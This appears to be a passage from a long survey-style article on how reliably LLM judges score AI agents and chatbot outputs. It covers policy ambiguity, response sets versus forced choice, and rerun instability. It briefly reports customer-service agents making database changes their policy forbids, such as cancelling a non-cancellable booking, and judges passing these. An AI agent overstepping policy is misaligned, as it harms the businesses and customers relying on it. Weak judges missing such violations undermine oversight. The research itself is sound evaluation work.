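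The conversations averaged about 17 turns and nearly four violations each. GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, and GPT-4o flagged 51% to 57%. GPT-5 identified the governing guideline and the right verdict for every turn in only 28% to 47% of conversations, but a judge can score low on this measure even if it gets most turns right. If a judge were right on 92% of turns, with independent errors, it would get every turn right in about a quarter of 17-turn conversations.

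The violations were also unusually hard to spot, because Yang and colleagues kept only those that another LLM judge had missed. This selection could have let in some cases that are not clear violations. Still, a small model they trained on 1,400 similar examples outperformed the leading general models, including on industries absent from its training. The judges therefore missed at least some violations because they had not learned to spot them, rather than because the guidelines were ambiguous.

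*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined judges on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer and can change records in a database. The benchmark scores each task by comparing the final database with the correct one. Im ran 2,160 conversations in the airline and retail parts of the benchmark and had GPT-4.1 mini judge each transcript twice, without the policy document.

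The judge agreed with itself on 98.2% of the conversations but with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and these accounted for almost all the disagreement. In one of them, the agent canceled a booking at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation ended pleasantly, and the judge passed it.

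A judge without the policy can hardly know that a cancellation breaks it, so giving the judge the document is a more telling test. Im and a second person labeled 120 of the conversations for whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and changed the database only when it should have. They confirmed that the agent had made a change it shouldn't have in 11 conversations, and found nothing wrong on any of the three questions in 55. The table compares judges that read the full transcripts against the benchmark's scoring and against a simple rule that only checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for it.

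| Evaluator | Policy supplied | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | No | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | No | 0 | 9 |

Giving the judges the policy document had almost no effect on the two weaker ones. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes but also marked 40 of the 55 correct conversations as failures. Its agreement with people on whether the agent had handled the task correctly fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

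Im describes the stronger judge as stricter, not more discriminating. It may have applied a different standard from the annotators, who had agreed to judge compliance by how things stood at the end of the conversation and so did not count mistakes the agent later corrected. A judge reading the policy literally could fail the same conversation for a missed step along the way. The simple rule did well, but it uses the benchmark's record of whether each task calls for a change, which most deployed services would have to create first.

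On the narrower question of policy compliance, no evaluator agreed with the human labels as often as answering "compliant" every time would. That answer would match the labels on 68.8% of conversations, after weighting the sample to represent all 2,160. The four evaluators in the main comparison (the benchmark's scoring, the simple rule, and GPT-4.1 mini with and without the policy) agreed with them on 59.5% to 67.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy agreed on 46%.

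Most conversations were compliant, so the constant answer is hard to beat on raw agreement, as it was for the refund refusals. Two of the evaluators also did not really address the question, because they ignore how the agent behaved along the way. The benchmark's scoring checks the final state of the database, and the simple rule checks only whether a change took place. Im cites a separate study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

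The human labels were uncertain too. Working separately, the two annotators agreed about compliance on 65% of the conversations (kappa 0.32). They then met, adopted the standard based on the end of the conversation, and relabeled all 120 conversations for compliance. Raw agreement rose to 74%, but kappa barely changed, at 0.31, because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often. They settled the remaining differences by discussion. A benchmark can therefore have a gold outcome for every task but a less certain answer to whether the agent followed the policy.

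### Policies with several defensible readings

The annotators' difficulty points to the second failure, in which careful readers of the same policy reach different verdicts. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues studied this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025), using OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave. They generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice, and collected responses from five OpenAI models.

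Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the full document and judged 5,000 responses as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42.

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The model supplied a detailed outline without the two topics. o3 judged this compliant because the outline contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude judged it non-compliant because deliberately omitting well-established theories violated the document's requirement of factual accuracy. The document requires accuracy but apparently does not specify whether true statements can be inaccurate because of what they omit.

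Claude was sometimes the more lenient judge. When a model explained how banks assess loans, Claude passed the answer as educational, while o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. After checking cases like these, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversights. The requests were designed to create conflicts, though, so a kappa of 0.42 is weak evidence of how often judges would disagree on everyday requests.

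Some of the document's principles also conflicted. It requires models to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information, so on some requests that could serve either research or harm, both helping and refusing broke a principle. In other cases, the document wasn't specific enough to separate good responses from poor ones. For example, when a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, a bare refusal and a refusal with useful safety advice both passed.

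Open questions of this sort can change a headline result considerably. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models' responses differed most, all five models failed the compliance check on 9.7% when a majority of judges had to flag a response, and on 49.4% when one judge's flag was enough.

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built entirely from cases in which a policy allows several outcomes. It uses Amazon's return policy, which requires most products to be in "original or unused condition" without defining the phrase. Its 40 return requests are based on this and other unclear clauses, and each is combined with 10 customer personalities. An agent's options include giving a full or partial refund, sending a replacement, refusing the request, and passing the case to a person.

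One of the requests closely resembles the headphones example. The customer opened a pair of headphones and tested them for about two hours, kept all the packaging, and had already received a warning about returning too many things. The customer asks whether this counts as reasonable use.

Three annotators read 10 of the requests along with the policy and marked every outcome that an agent might plausibly choose. They found three to five plausible outcomes per request, and they marked exactly the same set in only about one case in ten. This supports the claim that the requests are ambiguous, but it doesn't show how common such cases are, because Borkakoty and colleagues filtered an initial pool of 500 and chose 35 of the final 40 because a model gave different answers when it resolved the same request three times.

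Scoring the agents' conversations was hard for people too. Two annotators rated each of 15 conversations on 11 scales from 1 to 5, including policy adherence and reasoning quality. Their ratings matched exactly 23% of the time and were within one point 72% of the time. The researchers interpret the 72% figure as a sign that annotators agreed on the general direction and differed only on the exact number.

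That reading seems generous. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would match 20% of the time and be within one point of each other 52% of the time, or more if they avoided the extremes. Weighted kappa, the version of kappa for ordered scales, was only 0.04. Either the annotators barely agreed on which conversations were better, or nearly all the ratings fell within a narrow range. The policy's ambiguity could explain this, but so could vague scales or the small sample.

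The researchers still needed gold labels to calibrate their judge, GPT-5.4. When two annotators disagreed and discussion had not explicitly settled the rating, they used the higher one, which happened in about three quarters of disagreements. GPT-5.4 gave the same rating as the gold label 45% of the time and came within one point 84% of the time. Its ratings averaged 0.33 points higher than the labels, even though choosing the higher rating in unsettled disagreements had already raised the labels.

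Borkakoty and colleagues then compared GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 on 320 conversations. The three judges ranked the agent models in the same order but differed in severity. Across all scales, Claude's ratings averaged 3.10, GPT-5.4's 3.20 and Mistral's 4.17. On policy adherence, Mistral averaged 4.63 and the other two about 2.6. GPT-5.4's ratings on that scale had a rank correlation of 0.51 with Mistral's, but their weighted kappa was 0.08.

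A ranking of agents may therefore stay the same when the judge changes, even if the policy is ambiguous, but a claim about their absolute performance does not hold. With a pass mark of 4 for policy adherence, Mistral would pass most of these conversations, while the other two judges would probably pass only a minority.

When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agents an explicit rule for each unclear clause, the average policy-adherence score rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. This modest gain could come from better decisions by the agents, a clearer standard for the judge, or both. Another version, which dictated the resolution outright, did worse than the clarified policy on every dimension, apparently because it forced agents into outcomes that contradicted their own reasoning.

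### What a policy needs for a determinate verdict

A compliance verdict is determinate if everyone who understands the policy and knows the facts must reach the same verdict. Verdicts under the shop's promise to accept returns "in unused condition" are far from determinate. Weng and colleagues compared two versions of a policy on six points to certify that the versions were equivalent. These points are also a useful checklist for a single policy, and the table applies them to the headphones.

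| Point | What the shop's clause leaves open | Wording that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether headphones fall under this clause or a separate hygiene rule | This clause covers all electronics, including headphones. |
| Threshold | How much use makes an item "used" | Headphones are unused if they show no visible wear, even if the customer has tried them on. |
| Exceptions | Whether a fault changes anything | The shop refunds faulty headphones in any condition. |
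| Force | Whether the agent must refuse used items or only may | The agent must refund unused headphones and must refuse used ones. |
| Burden of proof | Whether the customer's word is enough | The customer must show the condition in a photograph. |
| Default | What to do if the condition is unclear | If there is no photograph, the agent must ask for one before deciding. |

Suppose the customer wore the headphones once, they work, and a photograph shows clean ear pads. Under the new wording, the agent had to pay the refund, so the refusal breaks the policy. The refusal follows the policy if the photograph shows scratches, but breaks it if the agent never asked for a photograph, whatever the condition of the headphones. Changing only the threshold, so that "unused" means never worn, would reverse the first verdict.

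The original clause guarantees that unused items will be accepted, but it does not require the agent to refuse used ones. Even if everyone agreed that the headphones were used, the agent could comply by either refusing the return or giving a refund as a gesture of goodwill.

Longer policies also need an order of priority for clauses that conflict. If the shop also tells its agents to keep regular customers happy, a refusal that follows the returns clause may break that instruction. Longer policies must also state what the judge should assess, because an agent that first refuses, then asks for the photograph and pays the refund has reached the right outcome but broken a rule on the way. Im's annotators had to settle this question before their second round of labeling.

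There is some evidence that drafting rules more clearly makes judges more consistent. If a rule says to "minimize harm", a model may switch unpredictably between counting only physical injury and also counting damage to someone's reputation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two methods from law. One repeatedly revises a rule to reduce disagreement among a panel of models about what complies with it. The other keeps the rule as written but gives the models instructions for interpreting it, much as courts follow principles for reading statutes.

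The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when every model gives the same verdict and highest when the verdicts are evenly split. Both methods reduced it significantly on 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations with chatbots. Lower entropy shows that the models agreed more, but not that they interpreted the rule as its writers intended. In the headphones example, every model could take "unused" to mean never worn when the shop meant free of visible wear.

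Precise rules also have drawbacks. He and colleagues point out that legislators sometimes leave rules vague on purpose, because a broad standard can handle cases that nobody foresaw. A shop may likewise want its agents to use discretion over a loyal customer or an unusual product. It can write that discretion into the policy, for example by stating that the agent may either refund or refuse headphones that someone has tried once. The verdict is then still determinate, because both decisions comply. Scoring becomes a problem when the policy leaves unclear whether the agent has that choice.

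No wording removes every borderline case. "Visible wear" is clearer than "unused", but people will still disagree about a faint mark on an ear pad. Im suggests turning each clause into a check on recorded events where possible and marking the parts that are still open to interpretation. For example, a log can show whether the agent asked for a photograph before refusing, but a judge must still decide whether the photograph shows wear. An evaluator could report the two results separately.

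A better-written policy also won't help if the judge ignores it, but an evaluator can easily test for that. The evaluator gives the judge the same refusal and photograph of clean ear pads twice, defining "unused" first as never worn and then as free of visible wear. The judge should pass the refusal under the first definition and fail it under the second. If both verdicts are the same, the judge is probably applying its own idea of a fair returns policy. Repeating the test with each definition reworded would show whether the verdict depends on the meaning or the phrasing.

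## What is lost when a rater must choose one answer

A rater who finds both verdicts on the headphones refusal reasonable still has to pick one if the question is yes or no, so a toss-up looks the same as a firm opinion in the gold label. Guerdan and colleagues call this format forced choice. They favor a response set instead, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. They work out what information forced choice discards and estimate how often that loss leads evaluators to pick the wrong judge.

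### Different opinions behind the same votes

A forum might want to hide a comment if at least 60% of its readers would accept "yes" as a reasonable answer to "Is this comment toxic?" If it lets readers answer only yes or no, the two populations of readers in the table would give it the same result.

| | Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Vote when forced (Yes / No) | Find Yes acceptable |
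|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 50% / 50% | 65% |
| Population 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% / 50% | 50% |

In population 1, the people who accept both answers split evenly when they have to choose, which adds 15 points to each side. Under its rule, the forum should hide the comment in population 1 and leave it up in population 2. But it can't tell the two populations apart from the votes, and polling more readers would only confirm the even split.

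Everyone in population 2 has a firm view, and they are split evenly between the two answers. In population 1, almost a third of readers would be content with either answer.

### Options, response sets and the translation matrix

A rater with two options can hold three response sets: only Yes, only No, or both. Three options allow seven response sets and five allow 31. For each item, let θ be the shares of raters who hold each response set, and let O be the shares who pick each option when forced. Guerdan and colleagues link the two with a forced-choice translation matrix, F:

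O = Fθ

Each column of F belongs to one response set and gives the probability that a rater with that set picks each option. For population 1 it looks like this:

| | Accepts only Yes | Accepts only No | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The share voting Yes is therefore 1 × 0.35 + 0 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50. A fuller version of the model adds a second matrix for rater errors, such as overlooking an option they would accept on a careful reading.

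The central theorem is that an evaluator can recover θ from O if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every response set a rater could hold contains exactly one option. It assumes that raters make no mistakes and that raters with the same response set choose in the same way.

The proof works by counting equations and unknowns. A yes-or-no task supplies two vote shares, but there are three response sets to estimate. The column for "accepts both" is also a mixture of the other two, so it adds no independent information. Moving 15 points from each single-answer group in population 2 to the group that accepts both produces population 1 without changing the votes.

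This problem remains even if the evaluator knows exactly how raters break ties, and it is worse when the evaluator doesn't, which is usually the case. If the vote splits evenly, the share of raters who find Yes acceptable could be anywhere from 50%, if nobody who voted No would also accept Yes, to 100%, if all of them would.

One way to make the task fully specified is to add a third option, Maybe, and tell raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. Each response set (yes, no, or both) then has its own option. Without this instruction, raters could also use Maybe for a mildly toxic comment or one they did not understand. In Civil Comments, a large dataset of toxicity ratings, the human labels combine "no" and "unsure" into one category, which hides some of the raters who found both answers reasonable.

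A tie-breaking instruction can also be enough for a particular purpose. If the forum tells readers to answer Yes whenever they consider Yes reasonable, population 1 votes 65% Yes and population 2 votes 50%. The forum still can't separate readers who accept only Yes from those who accept both, but it doesn't need that distinction to decide which comments to hide.

### Four ways to combine ratings

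Guerdan and colleagues distinguish four ways of combining several people's ratings of an item, which give these results for the forum:

| Method | What it records | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | The option most people pick when forced | Tie | Tie |
| Soft | The share who pick each option when forced | Yes 0.50, No 0.50 | Yes 0.50, No 0.50 |
| Hard response set | Every option acceptable to at least a chosen share, here 60% | Yes and No | Neither |
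| Soft response set | The share who accept each option | Yes 0.65, No 0.65 | Yes 0.50, No 0.50 |

Hard aggregation produces the usual gold label, from which evaluators compute kappas and alphas. The soft response set keeps the most information of the four. Its shares can add up to more than 1. With two options, the amount above 1 is the share of raters who accept both, which is 0.30 in population 1.

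A judge's answers lose information in the same way. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it writes one, but evaluators often keep only the most likely verdict. If a judge gives probabilities of 45% to a score of 3, 30% to 4 and 25% to 5, its most likely score is 3 but its mean score is 3.8. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean consistently approximated human preferences better than the most likely verdict did. Even the full distribution over single verdicts is not a response set, because a judge that answers Yes half the time may find both answers acceptable or may be unsure which one is correct.

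To compare a judge with people, the evaluator also needs a measure of distance. For forced choices, one option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where hₖ and jₖ are the shares of people and of the judge's runs that pick option k:

KL(h, j) = Σₖ hₖ ln(hₖ / jₖ)

For response sets, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the squared error. If Ωₖ is the share who accept option k, the error on one item is:

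Σₖ (Ωₖ(judge) − Ωₖ(people))²

Averaging over items gives the mean squared error. In both cases, zero is a perfect match.

In an example in the paper's appendix, a different judge scores best on each of the two measures. Of the people in the example, 40% accept only Yes, 50% accept only No, and 10% accept both but choose No when forced, so the forced vote is 40% Yes and 60% No. Judge A accepts only No in 60% of its runs. In the other 40%, it accepts both answers and chooses Yes when forced. Its forced choices therefore match people's exactly, and its KL divergence from them is zero. But Judge A accepts No in every run, while only 60% of people accept it.

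Judge B holds exactly the same response sets as the people but picks Yes when it accepts both. Its votes split 50% to 50%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.02, so it looks like the worse judge. On response sets its error is zero, compared with 0.17 for judge A. (The appendix reports 0.01 for judge A, because it lists No as acceptable in only 60% of the runs. The correct figure makes the example stronger.)

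### How often forced choice picks the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks built from existing datasets. One task was to judge whether online comments were toxic, three were to judge whether one statement follows from or explains another, and the rest were to rate summaries and chatbot replies on criteria such as fluency, relevance and factual accuracy. The judges were eight commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers sampled the judges' answers 10 times per item and used two prompts, one asking for the single option that best applied and the other for all options that could reasonably apply.

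They then gave the judges two jobs. In content filtering, a judge decides which outputs to suppress. In prevalence estimation, it estimates how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity. Both jobs use a cutoff τ, like the forum's 60%, and each has its own measure of success:

- Consistency = the share of items on which the judge and people fall on the same side of τ
- Bias = (share of items at or above τ for the judge) − (share at or above τ for people)

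For each measure of agreement, the researchers calculated how much worse its top-ranked judge did at the job than the best judge available.

The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so nobody had observed the human response sets. Guerdan and colleagues modeled them with a sensitivity parameter, β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one:

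β = P(positive option is in the response set | rater picked the negative option)

In population 1, 15 of every 50 people who voted No would also accept Yes, so β is 0.3. In population 2, β is zero. The share of people who find Yes acceptable is the share who voted Yes plus β times the share who voted No. For population 1, that is 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.65.

The judges had answered both prompts, so the researchers could estimate each judge's β directly. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that judges resolve indeterminate items differently from one another, and therefore cannot all resolve them as people do. That is probably right, but β also rises when a judge accepts both answers more often, so the range does not reflect tie-breaking alone.

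For human raters, the researchers tried a series of β values across the range found in the judges. Selecting judges by their agreement with majority labels led to worse choices even when β was small. Selecting by mean squared error on response sets gave the best judges at every β tested. KL divergence worked almost as well until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3, then fell behind. In the worst case, the judge selected with a standard measure performed 30% worse than the one selected with response sets. Guerdan and colleagues report 31% in the final published version, which includes a ninth model.

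On toxicity, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but came only fourth when ranked by forced-choice agreement, according to the code repository that Guerdan and colleagues released. An evaluator who relied on forced choices would therefore have passed it over. The version described here tested eight other models, of which Mistral Small was the best judge.

The toxicity task was also unusually contentious, because the researchers deliberately sampled comments that people had disagreed on. Results on other tasks varied. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge scored best on both Cohen's kappa and the bias measure. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one version of KL divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest bias. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

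That last result appeared even though human β was assumed to be zero, meaning that people's forced choices and response sets were the same. The reversal arose because the judges' forced choices differed from their response sets. Agreement was measured on the forced choices, but the downstream task used the response sets. Part of the loss comes from validating a judge with one prompt and using it with another. An evaluator who uses forced choices for both might lose less, but the experiments do not measure how much less.

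The model of raters is also simple. It gives every item in a task the same β and assumes that a rater who picked the positive option would never have accepted the negative one. That assumption fails in population 1, where 15 of the 50 people who voted Yes would also have accepted No. The judges are now old models, so the losses may differ in size for current ones. The theorem does not depend on these assumptions or on which judges were tested.

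Simulations in the appendix, with 50 artificial judges and 100 items, isolate the cause more cleanly. The researchers set how people and judges chose when they accepted several options. If people and judges leaned toward the same option, or if the task was fully specified, every measure of agreement worked for picking good judges. If they leaned in opposite directions, the measures based on majority labels failed. Several judges could tie for the best score on those measures even when some were much worse filters.

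Fully specifying the task also meant that one rating per item was enough to select judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item on an underspecified task.

### Repairing ratings that already exist

Many evaluators already have forced-choice ratings and cannot afford to collect them all again. Guerdan and colleagues suggest having people rate a small sample both ways, with a single choice and with a response set. The evaluator uses this sample to estimate how often someone who picked No would also have accepted Yes, then applies that estimate to the rest of the data.

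In the experiments, 100 such paired ratings were enough to select judges almost as good as those selected with complete response sets, although the appendix reports the number as 200, one for each item. Even 100 ratings leave noticeable uncertainty. If 50 people in the sample pick No and 15 of them would also accept Yes, the estimate of β is 0.3, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.43. For an evenly split comment, the share who find Yes acceptable could then be anywhere from 59% to 71%, a range that includes the forum's cutoff.

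The repair works on average but cannot correct the estimates for individual items. Suppose half the comments in a dataset resemble the one in population 1 and half resemble the one in population 2. Across the whole dataset β is 0.15, so for every comment the repair gives an estimate that 57.5% of people find Yes acceptable. The forum would then hide none of the comments, although it should hide half. By the theorem, this is unavoidable because both kinds of comment receive the same votes.

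The experiments could not have revealed this weakness. Without real human response sets, the paired ratings had to come from the researchers' model, which gives every item in a task the same β. A better test would have people rate a few hundred real items both by choosing one answer and by marking every answer they accept, then check whether β is similar for obvious and contested cases. It probably differs, since few people would accept both answers about a plain insult.

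### What evaluators can do

Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations, which apply to different stages of an evaluation:

1. If the instructions can still change, specify the task fully by telling raters what to do when more than one answer is reasonable.
2. If that isn't possible, collect response sets and compare the judge with people using a measure designed for them, such as the mean squared error.
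3. If forced-choice ratings already exist, collect a small sample rated both ways and use it to estimate the response sets.
4. If forced choices are all there will ever be, compare the full distributions of answers instead of the majority labels, preferably with KL divergence.

The fourth recommendation needs care because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The paper's main text favors putting the distribution of people's answers first, as in the formula above, but a figure caption in the appendix reverses the good and bad directions. With people's answers first, the divergence is also infinite if a judge never gives an answer that some people give. This can easily happen with 10 samples per item, so the evaluator has to add a small amount to the zero counts.

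An LLM judge needs only one prompt per item, whether it gives a single choice or a response set. For people, the extra effort depends on the number of options. Ticking both boxes on a yes-or-no question may be easier than struggling to choose one, but considering each of five options separately takes longer than choosing one. According to Guerdan and colleagues, one to three ratings per item are too few to represent the range of opinion, whichever measure the evaluator uses.

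The method covers only tasks with a fixed list of options. It does not apply to a judge that scores factual accuracy from 1 to 100, and it becomes unwieldy even with far fewer options. SummEval's raters used a five-point scale, which allows 31 response sets, but each summary had only eight ratings, so the researchers reduced the scale to two levels, counting 4 and 5 as positive.

### Contested terms that a judge settles silently

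Besides the statistical loss, a forced choice can decide what a contested word means without anyone noticing. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model gives a single reading of a word that has several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would ordinarily settle what it means.

One example is a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. A judge model checks each reply for problems such as personal political opinions, lopsided coverage and dismissal of the user's viewpoint, then assigns a bias score. The rubric is fairly detailed, but it relies on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints", "valid justification" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions understand differently.

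Suppose a user asks about rent control, and ChatGPT spends most of its answer on economists' objections. That coverage is appropriate if the answer should follow the balance of expert opinion, but lopsided if each side deserves equal space. The judge has to adopt one of these standards to produce a score. If nobody specified which one, a reader who sees a low bias score can't tell which standard the answer met. Defining bias explicitly would help, although borderline cases would remain, as they do for "visible wear".

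People and institutions constantly settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons why a judge model is different. One model can apply the same reading across a huge number of cases. Users tend to treat its confident answer as final, whereas they might argue with a person. A court that settles the meaning of a word gives reasons under a judge's name, and the losing side can often appeal, but an LLM's reading usually comes with no such procedure.

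The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often any of this does harm. The third reason seems the strongest for evaluations. A human annotation team that disagrees about "appropriate coverage" will usually argue about it and write down a rule, as Im's annotators did when they disagreed about compliance, whereas a judge model just returns the score.

Agreement between several judges doesn't remove the problem. He et al. revised rules until a panel of models gave more consistent verdicts. Gur-Arieh et al. object that this treats disagreement as noise. The models had disagreed in 85% of scenarios on one rule about benefit to humanity, and reasonable people may well differ on that question too. If the models had all agreed, they would still have chosen one moral position among several, and the choice would have been harder to spot.

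The objection is weaker when someone has the authority to decide what a term means. A shop can define "unused" however it likes for its own returns policy, so revising the clause until every judge reads it the same way does no harm if the shop approves the final wording. No company has comparable authority over what counts as a legitimate political viewpoint. For terms like this, the evaluator can at least publish the reading used, or score each answer under several readings.

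Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. One remedy they discuss is a moderation system in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system flags the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. This is a sensible use of inconsistency, but the results of Weng and colleagues suggest two limits. Weaker judges also change their verdicts after harmless rewording, so some flags will be false alarms. The system will also never flag a case if the judge applies the same narrow reading to every paraphrase.

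Asking the judge for a response set is a more direct way to find cases that fall between two categories. It does not help with cases that fit no category, because a response set contains only options already on the list.

### Whether a single choice is informative in itself

The forum must either hide the comment or leave it up, so it may seem reasonable to object to response sets and make raters choose too. A rater who accepts both answers but picks No has shown which way they lean, and a response set does not record that.

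Forced choices and response sets each contain information that the other lacks. Suppose the 30% of population 1 who accept both answers all pick No when forced to choose. The votes become 35% Yes and 65% No, but the response sets don't change, and each answer is still acceptable to 65%. A moderator who sees only the response sets has no reason to prefer either answer, even though No received almost twice as many votes as Yes.

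Response sets may also be biased. Psychologists often use forced choice because people who rate statements one at a time tend to agree with too many of them. Raters allowed to tick every reasonable answer could similarly tick more than they accept. The researchers had no human response sets to check this against.

The objection is weak because a forced choice mixes the rater's leaning with reasons that may have nothing to do with the forum's decision. One person picks No because they dislike accusing a stranger of toxicity. Another picks Yes because hiding one comment seems harmless. Each has applied a private rule for doubtful cases, and the forum may want a different one. A forum for children might hide any comment that 30% of readers could reasonably call toxic, while an archive of political debate might hide only those that 80% could. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff as a policy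 decision for whoever uses the ratings. If raters have already resolved their doubts by their own rules, the forum can't undo that and apply its own rule.

The objection also holds only if every use of a judge ends in a decision about each item. A researcher measuring how much of a chatbot's output is toxic doesn't have to decide whether to hide each output, and could report how many outputs most raters consider clearly toxic and how many more are open to dispute.

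A single choice is good enough when the raters face the same decision as the deployed system under the same rule. For example, if the forum's moderators know that they should leave doubtful comments up, their votes reflect that policy, and a judge that matches them works as intended. Forced choices also work well if few raters accept more than one answer, or if people and the judge break ties in the same way. But the evaluator needs at least some response sets to check either condition, because forced choices alone can't confirm it.

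For a yes-or-no item, it takes little extra effort for the rater to tick every answer that seems reasonable and then mark the one they would choose if they had to. A rater who ticks both verdicts on the headphones refusal and then marks "follows the policy" tells the evaluator which verdict they prefer and that a judge with the opposite verdict would not be wrong.

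## What disagreement between judges and between runs shows

Collecting response sets from people takes time, so it would help if evaluators could identify ambiguous items from the judge's own behavior. An evaluator could run a judge ten times on the headphones refusal and see whether the verdict changes, ask several judges the same question, or have one judge estimate how a hundred people would vote. These methods detect some ambiguity but miss a good deal of it, and a judge's verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the item.

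### Repeated runs of one judge

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how often verdicts change between runs. Two small OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs that return the most common verdict) / (all runs)

Instability averaged 13.6% but was concentrated in a minority of the pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs. GPT-4.1 mini reached 56% on one reasoning question. A rate above 50% is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict.

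The paper concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. The true figure is probably higher, because either run can produce the judge's less common verdict. If a judge picks the same answer in 80% of runs, its flip rate is 20%, but two runs will disagree 32% of the time. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the flips.

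Those runs used a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. At zero, the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but one pair still had a flip rate of 50%. The remaining variation may come from tiny rounding differences that arise when servers process requests together.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four newer judges ten times each at temperature zero and measured how often two runs disagreed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, the rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges all compared the same answers, so the fortyfold range reflects differences between the judges. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on one comparison in eight, while rerunning Haiku would reveal hardly any close calls.

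The items do have some effect on stability. MT-Bench, another benchmark in the study, consists of two-part conversations, and Ayyagari showed the judges each second question without the first. A judge might see a request to revise an earlier answer without seeing that answer. On second questions, two runs of Gemini disagreed about which of two models had scored higher in 7.5% of comparisons, compared with 5.4% on first questions. The other three judges were also less stable on second questions. Missing context seems to make verdicts less stable, but the effect is too small for instability to identify individual items reliably.

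Taking a majority vote over more runs makes a judge's verdict more repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the majority over 11 runs matched the majority over 50 runs 95% of the time on average. But even the 50-run majority shows only what that judge usually answers.

### Why a judge can be steady on an item that divides people

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether rerunning a model can identify the items people disagree on. The three researchers, all doctoral students, independently answered a yes-or-no question about each of 1,400 texts from 14 political science studies, such as whether the text concerned taxes. Seven open-weight models then labeled every text ten times at temperature 1. They also labeled each text with 64 versions of the prompt, which included or omitted parts such as the definition and the classification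 rules.

The table gives the share of texts whose label changed at least once in ten reruns. For the 64 prompts, it gives the approximate chance that two labels drawn at random differ, where 0 means all the labels match and 0.5 means they split evenly. The prompt figures cover the seven studies where people agreed most.

| Model | Reruns: people agreed | Reruns: people split | Prompts: people agreed | Prompts: people split |
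|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% | 0.041 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% | 0.084 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% | 0.037 | 0.135 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.053 | 0.161 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% | 0.072 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.058 | 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% | 0.186 | 0.173 |

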